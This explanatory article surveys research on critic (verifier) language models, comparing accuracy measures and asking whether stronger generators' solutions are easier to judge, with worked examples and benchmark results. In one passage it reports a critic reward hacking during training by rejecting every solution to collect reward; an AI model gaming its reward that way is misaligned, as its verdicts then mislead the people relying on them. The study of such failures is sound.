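# Are solutions from stronger models easier for a critic model to judge?

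## What does a critic model do, and how is its accuracy measured?

A critic model is a language model that reads a problem and a proposed solution and judges whether the solution is right. The model that wrote the solution is the generator. Papers also call the critic a verifier or a judge, and the generator a solver. Any general-purpose language model can fill either role, depending on its instructions, and a model can also judge its own solutions. A generator's strength is the share of problems it answers correctly.

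Developers use critics to select the best of several candidate answers and to provide rewards for training other models. They also hope to use critics to check models stronger than the critics themselves. Whether that can work depends on how a critic's accuracy changes as the models it judges get stronger.

One view holds that solutions from stronger generators are easier to judge because the correct ones have clear, valid steps, while weaker generators often reach the right answer through vague or faulty steps. Testing this view requires defining "easier to judge", because a critic can be good at recognising correct solutions but bad at catching wrong ones, and common accuracy measures combine these two abilities in different ways.

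### A solution and its critique

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, define that ability as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries", and illustrate it with a school arithmetic problem. Razors come four to a pack and cost $4.00 a pack. They are on sale at buy one, get one free, and the shopper, Heather, also has a $2.00 coupon. How much does each razor cost, in cents, if she buys two packs? The generator, Google's PaLM-2-L, reasoned roughly as follows:

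1. Two packs of four razors make 2 × 4 = 8 razors.
2. Each pack costs $4 and the coupon takes off $2, so she paid 2 × $4 − $2 = $6.
3. Each razor costs $6 / 8 = $0.75, so the answer is 75.

According to the critique, the solution handles the coupon correctly but overlooks that the second pack is free. Heather therefore paid for only one pack, which comes to $2 after the coupon, so each razor cost $2 / 8 = $0.25. The critique's verdict is "incorrect". PaLM-2-L wrote both the solution and the critique, so the model detected its own error when checking the solution.

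### Verdict, location and correction

This short critique judges the whole solution, locates the first wrong step (step 2), and corrects the answer from 75 to 25. A model may succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another, so researchers test them separately.

A critic model sees a problem and a solution, but no reference answer, and judges whether the solution is correct. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the critic writes an explanation and then a label, "Correct" or "Incorrect". If the output is unusable, for instance because the explanation ran past the length limit, it counts as a 50/50 guess between the two labels.

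Locating an error is harder than judging a whole solution, because a critic can correctly reject a solution for the wrong reason. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) splits each solution into numbered steps, and the critic must output the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is sound. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests critics on olympiad-level proofs by leading models. GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy (defined below) of about 90% on whole solutions, but only about 71% when it had to name the first error. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), language models struggled to find the error even when given the reference solution.

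Correcting a mistake is a separate skill from locating it, and some models found it easier. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested five models of that period on simple tasks such as sorting words or tracking shuffled objects. The best of them, GPT-4, identified the first mistake, or its absence, in 52.9% of cases. The researchers then told PaLM 2 where the mistake was in its own solutions, deleted everything from that step onward, and had it continue from there. This corrected 44% of the wrong answers on the shuffled-objects task.

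A right verdict is also weak evidence of a good critique. For *RealCritic* (2025), Tang, Li and colleagues asked human evaluators to grade critiques from an earlier test, *CriticBench* (2024). The verdict matched the label in 81.3% of the critiques, but nearly a third of those (26.0% of all critiques) had a poor analysis. *RealCritic* instead scores a critique by whether the solution rewritten after it is correct. Most experiments that vary the generator's strength score verdicts, however, so their results concern a critic's ability to accept and reject solutions much more than its ability to explain its verdicts.

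### Final-answer labels and step labels

To grade a critic, a researcher must already know which solutions are right. The easier method is to use a final-answer label, which marks a solution right or wrong by comparing only its last answer with a reference answer. For the razors, a program compares 75 with 25 and records "wrong". Zhou and colleagues use the program Math-Verify for this. When it finds no match, a language model checks whether the two answers are equivalent but written differently. Where a problem has many valid answers, as in logic puzzles, a program can test the answer against the puzzle's rules. Final-answer labels take so little work to produce that Luo and colleagues could start from a pool of 780,000 labelled responses.

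The alternative is to have people read the reasoning. Zheng and colleagues recruited experts with doctoral-level mathematics and asked them to mark the earliest wrong step. A step counts as wrong if it contains

- a mathematical error, such as a miscalculation;
- a logical error, such as an invalid deduction;
- a conceptual error, such as a misapplied definition;
- a completeness error, meaning that a necessary condition or justification is missing.

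The experts stop at the first error because it is debatable whether later steps are correct. For example, a solution might wrongly find x = 2 and then do flawless algebra with it. Pandit and colleagues instead label every step, using the rule that any step that relies on an earlier mistake is also wrong.

Step labels take a lot of human work and are not always certain. *Hard2Verify* took more than 500 hours of human work for 200 solutions. *ProcessBench* required three experts to agree on the same step, used up to five experts per solution, and discarded about 30% of solutions for lack of agreement or similar reasons. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may well have been among the hardest to judge.

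The two kinds of label can disagree about the same solution. Suppose a generator had written, "A pack holds 4 razors, so each razor is a quarter of a dollar, 25 cents." The final answer is right, but the reasoning ignores the price, the sale and the coupon. This solution has a hidden flaw, meaning an invalid, missing or unjustified step behind a correct final answer. A critic that rejects it is wrong according to the final-answer label but right according to the step label.

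The critic's instructions do not always match the label used to grade its verdict. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tell the critic to consider whether the reasoning is sound and logical, but grade its verdict by whether the final answer is correct (or, for puzzles, follows the rules). The prompt in *Critique to Verify* (2025) asks only whether the boxed final answer is correct. A critic that follows instructions to check the reasoning may be marked wrong for rejecting a correct answer because its reasoning is flawed. This would happen most with generators that often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning.

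### The measures

Four outcomes are possible. The critic can accept or reject a correct solution, and it can accept or reject a wrong one. Two rates summarise them:

- **Acceptance rate** (A): the share of correct solutions that the critic accepts. Papers call it the true positive rate, or TPR.
- **Detection rate** (D): the share of wrong solutions that the critic rejects. Papers call it the true negative rate, or TNR.

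The terms "positive" and "negative" can be confusing because papers differ on which outcome is positive. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), positive means acceptance, so a false positive is a wrong solution that the critic accepted. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), positive means an unmet requirement, so a false positive is a met requirement that the critic judged unmet.

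Let p be the generator's strength, that is, the share of its solutions that are correct. The other measures then follow from A, D and p:

- **Overall accuracy**, the share of all verdicts that are right: p × A + (1 − p) × D
- **Balanced accuracy**, the average of the two rates: (A + D) / 2
- **Precision**, the share of correct solutions among those the critic accepts: p × A / [p × A + (1 − p) × (1 − D)]
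- **Verifier gain**, the improvement that comes from keeping only accepted solutions: precision − p

Balanced accuracy is the only one of these four that does not contain p. A critic that accepts everything scores 50%, since A is 100% and D is 0%, and so does a critic that rejects everything. *VerifierBench* (2026) rescales the figure to A + D − 100, in percentage points, so that a critic with a constant verdict scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. *ProcessBench* and *Hard2Verify* also report the harmonic mean of the two rates, which drops towards zero if either rate does and so penalizes unequal rates more than balanced accuracy does.

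Lu and colleagues introduced verifier gain to estimate how much more often the final answer will be right if a system keeps drawing new solutions from the generator until the critic accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the accuracy of the accepted answer approaches the critic's precision, so the benefit approaches precision minus the generator's own accuracy, p. They tested the formula with real resampling on 144 pairings of generator and critic, and its predictions tracked the actual improvement more closely with ten attempts than with three. Zhou and colleagues use a similar measure. For each problem, they compute the share of accepted solutions that are correct, or use the generator's own accuracy if the critic rejects every attempt.

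### Why overall accuracy misleads

Overall accuracy is the most familiar measure and the least suitable one for comparing generators of different strength. Suppose, for example, that a weak generator is right 30% of the time, and the critic accepts 95% of its correct solutions and rejects 70% of its wrong ones. A strong generator is right 90% of the time, and the same critic accepts 99% of its correct solutions but rejects only 20% of its wrong ones. The figures below are for 1,000 solutions from each generator.

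| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 300 | 900 |
| Correct solutions accepted | 285 | 891 |
| Wrong solutions | 700 | 100 |
| Wrong solutions rejected | 490 | 20 |
| Overall accuracy | 77.5% | 91.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 82.5% | 59.5% |
| Precision | 57.6% | 91.8% |
| Verifier gain | 27.6 points | 1.8 points |

The strong generator's solutions are much easier to judge as measured by overall accuracy, but the critic accepts 80 of the 100 wrong ones. Balanced accuracy is 23 points lower than for the weaker generator, and verifier gain falls from about 28 points to about 2.

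A critic that accepts every solution without reading it is right whenever the generator is right, so its overall accuracy equals the generator's, which is 30% for the weak generator and 90% for the strong one. The 91.1% in the table is therefore only 1.1 points above what this critic would score on the strong generator's solutions.

Overall accuracy can also be written as D + p × (A − D). If a critic accepts correct solutions more reliably than it catches wrong ones, so that A exceeds D, its overall accuracy rises with the generator's strength even if the critic's behaviour does not change. In the example, a critic that kept its rates of 95% and 70% on the strong generator would have scored 92.5%. The larger share of correct solutions therefore accounts for slightly more than all of the apparent improvement. For a harsh critic, with D above A, overall accuracy is biased in favour of weak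 generators.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows the same problem in choosing between critics. In a set of 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% violated a safety rule, one critic caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while a second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second critic had higher overall accuracy, 90% to 85%, because harmless responses were so common, but the first had higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%. In 100,000 simulated cases, choosing by balanced accuracy selected the critic that best ranked a group of models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for overall accuracy. The paper's supporting argument assumes that a critic has the same two rates for every model it judges. Experiments with generators of different strength test this assumption.

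An imbalance between right and wrong solutions can distort a critic's training as well as its measured accuracy. In *Critique to Verify*, about 75% of the solutions in the initial training set were wrong, so a critic could be right 75% of the time by rejecting every solution. The critic began reward hacking, which means it collected reward without learning the task properly. Using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions fixed the problem.

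Verifier gain needs some caution too, because it also depends on p. Putting the formula for precision into the definition and rearranging gives

verifier gain = p × (1 − p) × (A + D − 1) / (share of solutions accepted).

The term A + D − 1 measures how well the critic separates right from wrong, and is balanced accuracy on another scale. The term p × (1 − p) measures how mixed the generator's output is, and it shrinks as the generator approaches perfection. A generator that is right 90% of the time leaves at most 10 points to gain. If the critic's rates had stayed at 95% and 70%, the gain on the strong generator would have been 6.6 points, so most of the fall from 27.6 comes from the lack of room for improvement, and only about 5 points come from worse judgement. A small verifier gain therefore shows that a critic adds little in practice, but not necessarily that the solutions are hard to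 judge.

The effect of correction also depends on the generator's accuracy. On the shuffled-objects task, Tyen and colleagues' repair method fixed many wrong answers but spoiled a few right ones. They calculated that it would raise a generator's accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. Accuracy would fall in the second case because the generator makes so few mistakes that the method would spoil more answers than it fixed.

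Balanced accuracy is the best single number for comparing which solutions are easier to judge, but reporting the acceptance rate and the detection rate side by side is better, because their average can stay level while one rises and the other falls. The two kinds of error also have different consequences. When a critic supplies training rewards, accepting bad work may teach the generator to produce more of it, while rejecting good work mainly slows learning. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* makes this distinction but doesn't measure either effect.

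Each rate is also less reliable when it is based on few solutions, as can happen with wrong solutions from strong generators and correct solutions from weak ones. In *Hard2Verify*, only 4 of the 72 proofs by Claude Sonnet 4 were fully correct, so changing a critic's verdict on one of them would move its acceptance rate for that model's correct proofs by 25 percentage points. To reduce this unreliability, Zhou and colleagues draw 64 solutions per problem from each generator and keep eight for the critic, four correct and four wrong where the generator produced enough of both.

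## Why might a stronger model's solution be easier to judge?

To build the *RealCritic* benchmark, Tang and colleagues had to decide which generators should supply the solutions that critics would examine. They based the choice on an argument about what strong and weak generators write, one part concerning correct solutions and the other wrong ones:

- When a strong generator is right, its solution has few flaws. A weak generator often reaches the right answer through ambiguous or wrong steps.
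- When a strong generator is wrong, it still writes out more of its reasoning than a weak one does, which gives the critic more to work on.

The two claims rest on different features of a solution, its length and how many errors it contains. These can vary independently, so one claim could be true and the other false.

### Two right answers

Tang and colleagues illustrate the claim about correct solutions with two models' answers to a problem that asks how many decimal digits 1/2¹⁰ has. One model has 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, whose count is a rough measure of a model's size), and the other has 72 billion. Both correctly answer 10, but they present the smaller model's solution as an example of flawed reasoning.

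A full solution can multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by 5¹⁰:

1/2¹⁰ = 5¹⁰/10¹⁰ = 9,765,625/10,000,000,000 = 0.0009765625

A critic can check this solution step by step. Since 2 × 5 = 10, the denominator becomes 10¹⁰. Dividing by 10¹⁰ moves the decimal point ten places, and 9,765,625 does not end in a zero, so all ten decimal places are needed. If each step is correct, so is the answer, and the critic doesn't have to find its own method.

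The correct answer, 10, is also the exponent in the question. Suppose a solution stated only that the exponent is 10, so there are 10 digits. That rule works for powers of 2, but the solution doesn't explain why, and the rule doesn't hold for every base. For example, 1/4¹⁰ has 20 decimal digits, and the decimals of 1/3¹⁰ never end. A critic might work out the answer independently and accept the solution. It might reject the solution because the step has no justification. Or it might attempt the missing calculation, count only the digits of 9,765,625, and wrongly change the answer to 7. Only acceptance would match the final-answer label.

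### Two wrong answers

In the other pair of examples, the same two models both answer a coin-flip problem incorrectly, but they differ in how much of their reasoning they show.

A simpler, invented problem shows what the extra text is worth. Someone flips a fair coin four times. What is the probability of exactly two heads? The right answer is 3/8. One wrong solution consists of a single sentence: "Heads and tails are equally likely, so the probability is 1/2." Another goes as follows:

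1. Four flips have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 equally likely sequences.
2. One head can fall on any of the 4 flips and the other on any of the remaining 3, so 4 × 3 = 12 sequences have two heads.
3. The probability is 12/16 = 3/4.

A critic can confirm step 1 and then find that step 2 counts every sequence twice, because heads on flips one and three is the same outcome as heads on flips three and one. Halving 12 gives 6, and step 3 then gives 6/16 = 3/8. The critic corrects one count and keeps the rest of the method. The one-sentence solution contains almost nothing the critic can reuse, so correcting it requires counting the sequences from scratch.

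The shorter solution is probably easier to reject, though, because it contains no calculation. The longer solution has a plausible mistake among sound steps, and a careless critic might miss the mistake.

### Noticing an error, locating it and fixing it

The claim that more reasoning gives a critic more to work on is about locating and fixing errors, but the detection rate depends only on whether the critic notices them. The extra text helps only if the critic has not already decided to approve the solution.

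Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), much the same team that built *RealCritic*, examined many critiques while training a critic called SCRIT in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*. Their base model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was prone to "rubber-stamping", which means approving wrong steps without understanding the mathematics. Extra reasoning is of little use to such a critic. In other cases, the critic approved every intermediate step and then declared the final answer wrong, without locating the error.

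A critic can locate an error without understanding it. In a problem about counting handshakes, the critic named step 2 as the first error, as the human annotator had, but misunderstood the mistake and "corrected" the answer to 22 when the true answer was 12. For this reason, a critic in the SCRIT experiments got credit for locating an error only if its correction also led to the right answer. The step it named could be one away from the human label, because a mistake can often be assigned to either of two neighbouring steps.

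The first errors that the base model identified also came mostly in the early steps of a solution, so much of a long wrong solution may build on the mistake. This later text can expose the mistake by leading to an absurd result, but it can also make a false claim look well supported.

### The argument as premises

Written out in full, and extended from locating errors to judging whole solutions, the argument needs five empirical premises:

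1. Correct solutions from strong generators have fewer hidden flaws than correct solutions from weak ones. *(Empirical)*
2. Critics accept correct solutions more often when they have no hidden flaws. *(Empirical)*
3. So critics have a higher acceptance rate on strong generators. *(Follows from 1 and 2)*
4. Strong generators write out more reasoning in their wrong solutions than weak ones do. *(Empirical)*
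5. The more reasoning a wrong solution contains, the more easily a critic can locate and fix the error. *(Empirical)*
6. Whatever makes an error easier to locate and fix also makes it easier to notice. *(Empirical)*
7. So critics have a higher detection rate on strong generators. *(Follows from 4, 5 and 6)*
8. So critics have a higher balanced accuracy on strong generators. *(Follows from 3 and 7)*

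Tang and colleagues rely on premises 1 and 4 and on something like premise 5. Premise 6 is an addition, needed only if the argument's conclusion is about verdicts. It is also the least plausible of the five, as the coin example suggests.

The argument also makes a large assumption, that strong and weak generators make the same mistakes and differ only in how much they write. If a strong generator's mistakes are subtler, a critic may find them harder to notice however much reasoning surrounds them. When Zhou and colleagues measured both rates, acceptance rose slightly with the generator's strength, as step 3 predicts, but detection fell sharply, contrary to step 7.

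The two parts of the argument are also in tension. If strong generators also write more when they are right, a critic has more sound steps to object to by mistake. Suppose it wrongly objects to each sound step 2% of the time, independently of the others. It would then accept about 90% of flawless five-step solutions, but only about 67% of flawless twenty-step ones. Fewer flaws raise the acceptance rate and more steps lower it, and the argument gives no reason to expect the first effect to be larger.

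### How *RealCritic* selects its solutions

The selection rule in *RealCritic* follows from this argument. It takes correct solutions from the weakest model available and wrong solutions from the strongest, so that the critic has something to critique in both cases. A critic could only agree with a flawless solution, and if it were given a wrong answer with no reasoning, it would have to solve the problem from scratch.

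The rule has a side effect, which is that only two of the four possible combinations are in the benchmark.

| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | Present | Absent |
| Wrong solutions | Absent | Present |

Testing the argument would require comparing the two cells in each row. *RealCritic* does not allow that comparison, because generator strength and correctness vary together and Tang and colleagues do not report critic scores by generator. Their only evidence for the argument is the two pairs of examples, which probably exaggerate the contrast, since one model is 144 times the size of the other and the smaller is not among the benchmark's listed generators.

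The rule also makes polished writing a misleading cue. Tidy, confident writing is normally some evidence that a solution is right, because it tends to come from generators that are usually right. *RealCritic* takes its correct solutions from the generators most likely to write badly and its wrong ones from those most likely to write well. A critic that relies on tidy writing will therefore reject correct solutions and approve wrong ones.

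If every correct solution were messy and every wrong one tidy, this critic, which accepts tidy solutions and rejects messy ones, would have a balanced accuracy of 0%. A critic with the opposite rule would score 100% without checking any mathematics. *RealCritic* partly avoids this problem because it scores the rewritten solution instead of the verdict.

Earlier researchers also preferred well-developed wrong solutions, but for a different reason. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), people labelled the individual steps of 75,000 solutions to train a reward model, which scores solutions step by step. The researchers prioritized "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current reward model rated highly but whose final answer was wrong. The reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these, so the researchers expected labels for them to be more informative.

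Luo and colleagues adapted the idea for their benchmark of critics. For each arithmetic or factual question, they found the most common wrong answer and favoured longer solutions among those that reached it. On the arithmetic problems, a solution two sentences longer than another was about 2.7 times as likely to be selected. They expected the longer wrong solutions to be more convincing and their flaws harder for weak critics to detect.

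One group chose wrong solutions with written-out reasoning because they give critics more to examine, and the other chose them because they are harder to recognize as wrong. Both could be right, since written-out reasoning may help a critic that is already looking for a mistake but make a critic less likely to start looking.

The two benchmarks select correct solutions in opposite ways. Luo and colleagues tried to exclude solutions with hidden flaws. They favoured longer correct solutions, citing earlier evidence that solutions with more steps are more often accurate, and they dropped their two smallest generators because the solutions were of very low quality. *RealCritic* deliberately takes correct solutions from the generators most likely to produce hidden flaws.

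Each policy suits the way its benchmark scores critics. Luo and colleagues label solutions by their final answers, so a critic loses a point if it rejects a correct answer because the solution's reasoning is bad. In *RealCritic*, the same critic can fix the reasoning, keep the answer and get full credit. It loses the point only if its objection leads it to a wrong answer.

### What happened to the correct solutions

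*RealCritic* covers eight sets of problems, five in mathematics and three in science, from school arithmetic to graduate-level questions. Models critique other models' solutions, critique their own, and do so over several rounds. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did better than conventional language models in all these settings, even though some of those models solved the problems directly about as well. When conventional models critiqued their own work, they were sometimes less accurate than without any critique.

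The most relevant result is that a critic can make correct solutions wrong. In the main test, half of the solutions are correct at the start, so a critic that changed nothing would score 50%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 26.8%. Only 51 of the 190 solutions were correct after its critique, down from 95, so it made at least 44 correct solutions wrong, and more if it repaired any of the others.

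We can estimate these losses for every set of problems from the SCRIT experiments, which used the same benchmark. Tang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both on wrong solutions alone and on a balanced set. The balanced score is the average of the share of wrong solutions that the critic corrects and the share of correct solutions that it keeps right. The share kept right is therefore twice the balanced score minus the share corrected, assuming that the wrong solutions in the two tests are about equally hard to correct.

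| Problems | Wrong solutions corrected | Score on balanced set | Correct solutions kept (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 79.5% | 88.3% | 97% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 51.1% | 72.0% | 93% |
| ARC-C (school science) | 80.6% | 85.2% | 90% |
| Minerva Math | 15.7% | 47.1% | 79% |
| College Math | 27.6% | 50.9% | 74% |
| OlympiadBench | 19.5% | 44.6% | 70% |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 27.4% | 42.1% | 57% |
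| GPQA (graduate science) | 16.3% | 31.1% | 46% |

On four of the eight sets, the model did worse than a critic that left every solution unchanged. By this estimate, it made more than half of the correct solutions on GPQA wrong. Even o1-mini fell below 50% on GPQA and just below 50% on Minerva Math. Averaged over all eight sets, o1-mini corrected 12 percentage points more of the wrong solutions than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did, but preserved only about 4 points more of the correct ones.

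These losses fit the argument if weak generators' correct solutions are full of flaws that mislead critics. GPQA questions have four options, so a generator that guesses is right a quarter of the time, and its correct answers may come with worthless reasoning. A simpler possible cause is that critics get hard problems wrong themselves and replace good solutions with their own. To separate these explanations, someone would have to test whether the same critic wrongly changes fewer correct solutions to the same problems when they come from a strong generator.

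### What SCRIT adds about generators

The SCRIT paper reports some results by generator, but they come from building the training data, not from testing a critic's accuracy. Tang and colleagues collected about 665,000 solutions from seven generators, half correct and half wrong. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critiqued each solution using a correct reference solution and wrote a correction. The same model then checked the correction without the reference, and the researchers kept the critique only if the correction passed.

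About 51% of the critiques passed. The pass rate depended far more on the difficulty of the problem than on which model wrote the solution. It ranged from 91.8% on school arithmetic to 27.1% on olympiad problems, but only from 48.9% to 57.4% across the models that wrote the solutions.

That is weak evidence against the argument. The critic could see a correct solution, which removes much of the difficulty of judging. A critique also passed if the model approved its own correction, whether or not its original verdict was right. Finally, the rates combine correct and wrong solutions, so if generator strength affects the two in opposite ways, the effects could largely cancel out.

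In another experiment, the researchers trained SCRIT on solutions from one generator at a time, using 10,000 examples. Its average score for critiquing and correcting was between 55.9% and 56.5%, compared with 56.8% when it was trained on a mixture of all seven. Because the test solutions were the same each time, the experiment shows that a critic can learn about equally well from any of these generators, but it doesn't show whether their solutions are equally easy to judge.

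## How often does a right answer hide faulty reasoning, and do weaker models do it more?

Hidden flaws are rare in school arithmetic and common in olympiad mathematics, where human readers have found them in a third or more of the solutions with a right answer. The argument behind *RealCritic* depends on weak generators producing more hidden flaws than strong ones. That is harder to test, because strong generators also get right answers on harder problems, where hidden flaws are more common. The few comparisons of weak and strong generators on the same problems tend to support the claim, but they are small.

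### Six kinds of hidden flaw

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, classified the hidden flaws of a small model with 4 billion parameters. They had trained it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and had rewarded it only for correct final answers. Another model drafted a list of flaws, and four annotators with training in advanced mathematics then checked and refined it against the solutions. They ended up with six kinds:

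- **Unchecked preconditions** (34 cases). The solution uses an operation without checking that it is allowed. For example, a generator looking for the largest solution of x² = 2x might divide both sides by x and get x = 2. This loses the solution x = 0, but 2 is larger anyway.
- **Numerical coincidence** (22 cases). An invalid method happens to produce the right number. Crossing out the 6s in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct.
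- **Overgeneralisation** (21 cases). The solution checks a few cases and declares a general rule. It finds that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it is always even. This is true, but three cases do not prove it.
- **Miracle steps** (21 cases). The right answer appears without a derivation. For example, a solution sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and on the next line gives x = 73, which is correct.
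- **Unverified assumptions** (18 cases). The solution assumes that a triangle is equilateral in order to calculate its largest possible area. The largest triangle is in fact equilateral, but the solution gives no reason to think so.
- **Irrelevant errors** (15 cases). The solution finds x = −5 when the correct value is 5, but the question asks only for the absolute value of x.

Some of these flaws are easy to see and others are not. In one problem, each round reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 units, and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model reversed the three operations in the correct order but counted each one as a full round, so it reversed two rounds instead of six.

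Each round sends (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y), so two rounds return any point to where it started. Reversing two rounds therefore gives the same result as reversing six, and the answer, (−7, −1), is right. The solution's calculations are all correct, but it assigns points to the wrong rounds, and a critic that checks only the arithmetic will miss this one mistake.

Miracle steps probably have a different cause. Mang and colleagues had the model answer each problem without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other hidden flaws. On AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the right answer about 6% of the time. Many of the right answers may have been in the model's training data, and the model may have output them when its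 derivation failed, although the experiment shows only a correlation.

If memorised answers do cause hidden flaws, greater strength may not remove them, since a larger model can memorise more.

### What *ProcessBench* found

In December 2024, Zheng and colleagues published what they believed was the first evidence that correct answers hide flawed reasoning more often as problems get harder. The solutions in *ProcessBench* came from twelve open models in the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The expert annotators hesitated over the harder problems, so the researchers gave them reference solutions to consult.

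| Problems | Solutions with a right answer | With a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 200 | 7 (3.5%) |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 500 | 94 (18.8%) |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 (32.2%) |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 500 | 259 (51.8%) |

The true shares may be higher, because annotators found it harder to agree on flawed solutions than on sound ones, and the researchers discarded any solution the annotators couldn't agree on.

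Zheng and colleagues also calculated the share of right answers with faulty reasoning for each generator. No generator had a notably higher share than the others, though all had more hidden flaws on harder problems. This counts against the claim that weaker generators more often reach right answers through faulty reasoning. If a model with 1.5 billion parameters did so often and one with 72 billion did so rarely, the difference should have been visible.

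But the benchmark could easily have missed a moderate difference between generators. The 500 right-answer solutions from OlympiadBench came from eight generators, or about 62 each. About 32% of them had flawed reasoning, so the rates for two generators would have to differ by about 16 percentage points before the gap clearly exceeded chance. On GSM8K, only seven right-answer solutions from all twelve generators had flawed reasoning.

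The researchers also left four less accurate models, including both models with 1.5 billion parameters, out of OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, where hidden flaws are most common. A software bug removed two of the larger models from MATH.

### Each generator chooses its own problems

A more basic difficulty is that a hidden flaw can only occur in a solution with a right answer, so the comparison covers only the problems each generator answered correctly. For a weak generator, those are mostly easy problems, which produce few hidden flaws. This makes the weak generator look better than it is.

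In an invented example with 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones, the weak generator has more hidden flaws than the strong one at both levels of difficulty.

| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on easy problems | 80 | 100 |
| Flawed solutions among them | 8 (10%) | 5 (5%) |
| Right answers on hard problems | 10 | 60 |
| Flawed solutions among them | 5 (50%) | 18 (30%) |
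| Flawed share of all right answers | 13 of 90 (14.4%) | 23 of 160 (14.4%) |

The overall shares are identical because only 10 of the weak generator's 90 right answers are on hard problems, compared with 60 of the strong generator's 160.

*ProcessBench* compares generators within each set of problems, which removes the difference in difficulty between school arithmetic and olympiads but not the differences within a set, which can be large. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reports hidden flaws for a generator with 62 billion parameters on MATH. Their share averaged 8%, but was under 5% at the easiest of the five difficulty levels and 30% at the hardest. The generator was the same throughout, so the whole increase came from the problems.

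The same researchers looked at problems where the generator's most common answer was wrong and only one of its 256 attempts reached the right answer. They estimated that about 30% of these successful attempts had hidden flaws in their reasoning. A generator that almost always fails on a problem resembles a weak generator, so this result gives some indirect support to the claim that weaker models more often reach right answers through faulty reasoning.

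A simple model shows why one would expect this. For a given problem, let s be the chance that a generator produces a fully sound solution, and let c be the chance that an unsound attempt still ends in the right answer. Then

flawed share of right answers = (1 − s) × c / [s + (1 − s) × c].

Suppose flawed reasoning reaches the right answer 5% of the time. If a generator reasons soundly 90% of the time, only 0.6% of its right answers hide flawed reasoning. If it reasons soundly 10% of the time, the share is 31%. That share rises to 69% on four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing lets flawed reasoning reach the right answer about 25% of the time.

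So if c is the same for both generators, the weaker one must have more hidden flaws on any given problem. The stronger generator could lose this advantage if its c is much higher than the weaker one's. Its c might be higher because it may have memorised more answers, and because its mistakes may be small slips that are less likely to make the answer wrong.

### Comparisons between generators

The best way to remove the effect of difficulty is to give several generators the same problems. Mang and colleagues did this with 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but only through flawed reasoning. Four leading 2025 models then answered each question once, and people read the solutions.

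| Generator | Right answers | With a hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 (48%) |

All four generators answered most of the questions correctly, so they were judged on nearly the same problems. The fewer right answers a generator had, the larger the share of those answers with hidden flaws in the reasoning, as expected from the claim about weak generators. Four models would fall into this order by chance one time in 24. The gap between GPT-5 and o4-mini is probably real, but the gaps between adjacent models in the table could easily be noise.

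Because o4-mini tended to leave out steps, the annotators sometimes found its reasoning too brief to assess, which may have raised its flawed share. All four percentages are probably higher than they would be on ordinary competition problems, because the researchers chose questions that can be answered correctly by bad reasoning.

On these questions, the flaws were often gaps in otherwise competent work. On a question about the 2023rd row of a triangular array of numbers, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 calculated some early rows, saw a key quantity return to an earlier value, and asserted without proof that the pattern would repeat. On a geometry question, all the models overlooked that four points on a line could come in different orders.

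Mang and colleagues also trained two versions of the small model, one on final answers alone and the other with a reward model that scored the reasoning against a list of criteria for each problem. Among the solutions that people checked, the second version had more right answers, 457 compared with 403. A slightly smaller share of its right answers had flawed reasoning (33.5%, against 37.7% for the first version), but a difference this small could be due to chance.

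The kinds of flaw changed more than that. Training on the reasoning reduced miracle steps from 175 cases to 50, but irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118. The second version wrote longer solutions, which gave it more chances to make small slips. On the reflection problem, for instance, it proved that two rounds cancel out, used that to get the right answer, and then made an arithmetic error in an unnecessary final check.

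An older measurement, from *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024), covers a wider range of model strength. It used a model trained to score individual steps to estimate the share of correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. That share fell as the generators' accuracy rose, then levelled off at about 20%. This suggests that very weak generators have more hidden flaws, but that beyond some point greater strength makes little difference. The plateau may partly come from the scoring model. If it wrongly flags some sound solutions, the estimate cannot fall to zero however good the generators are.

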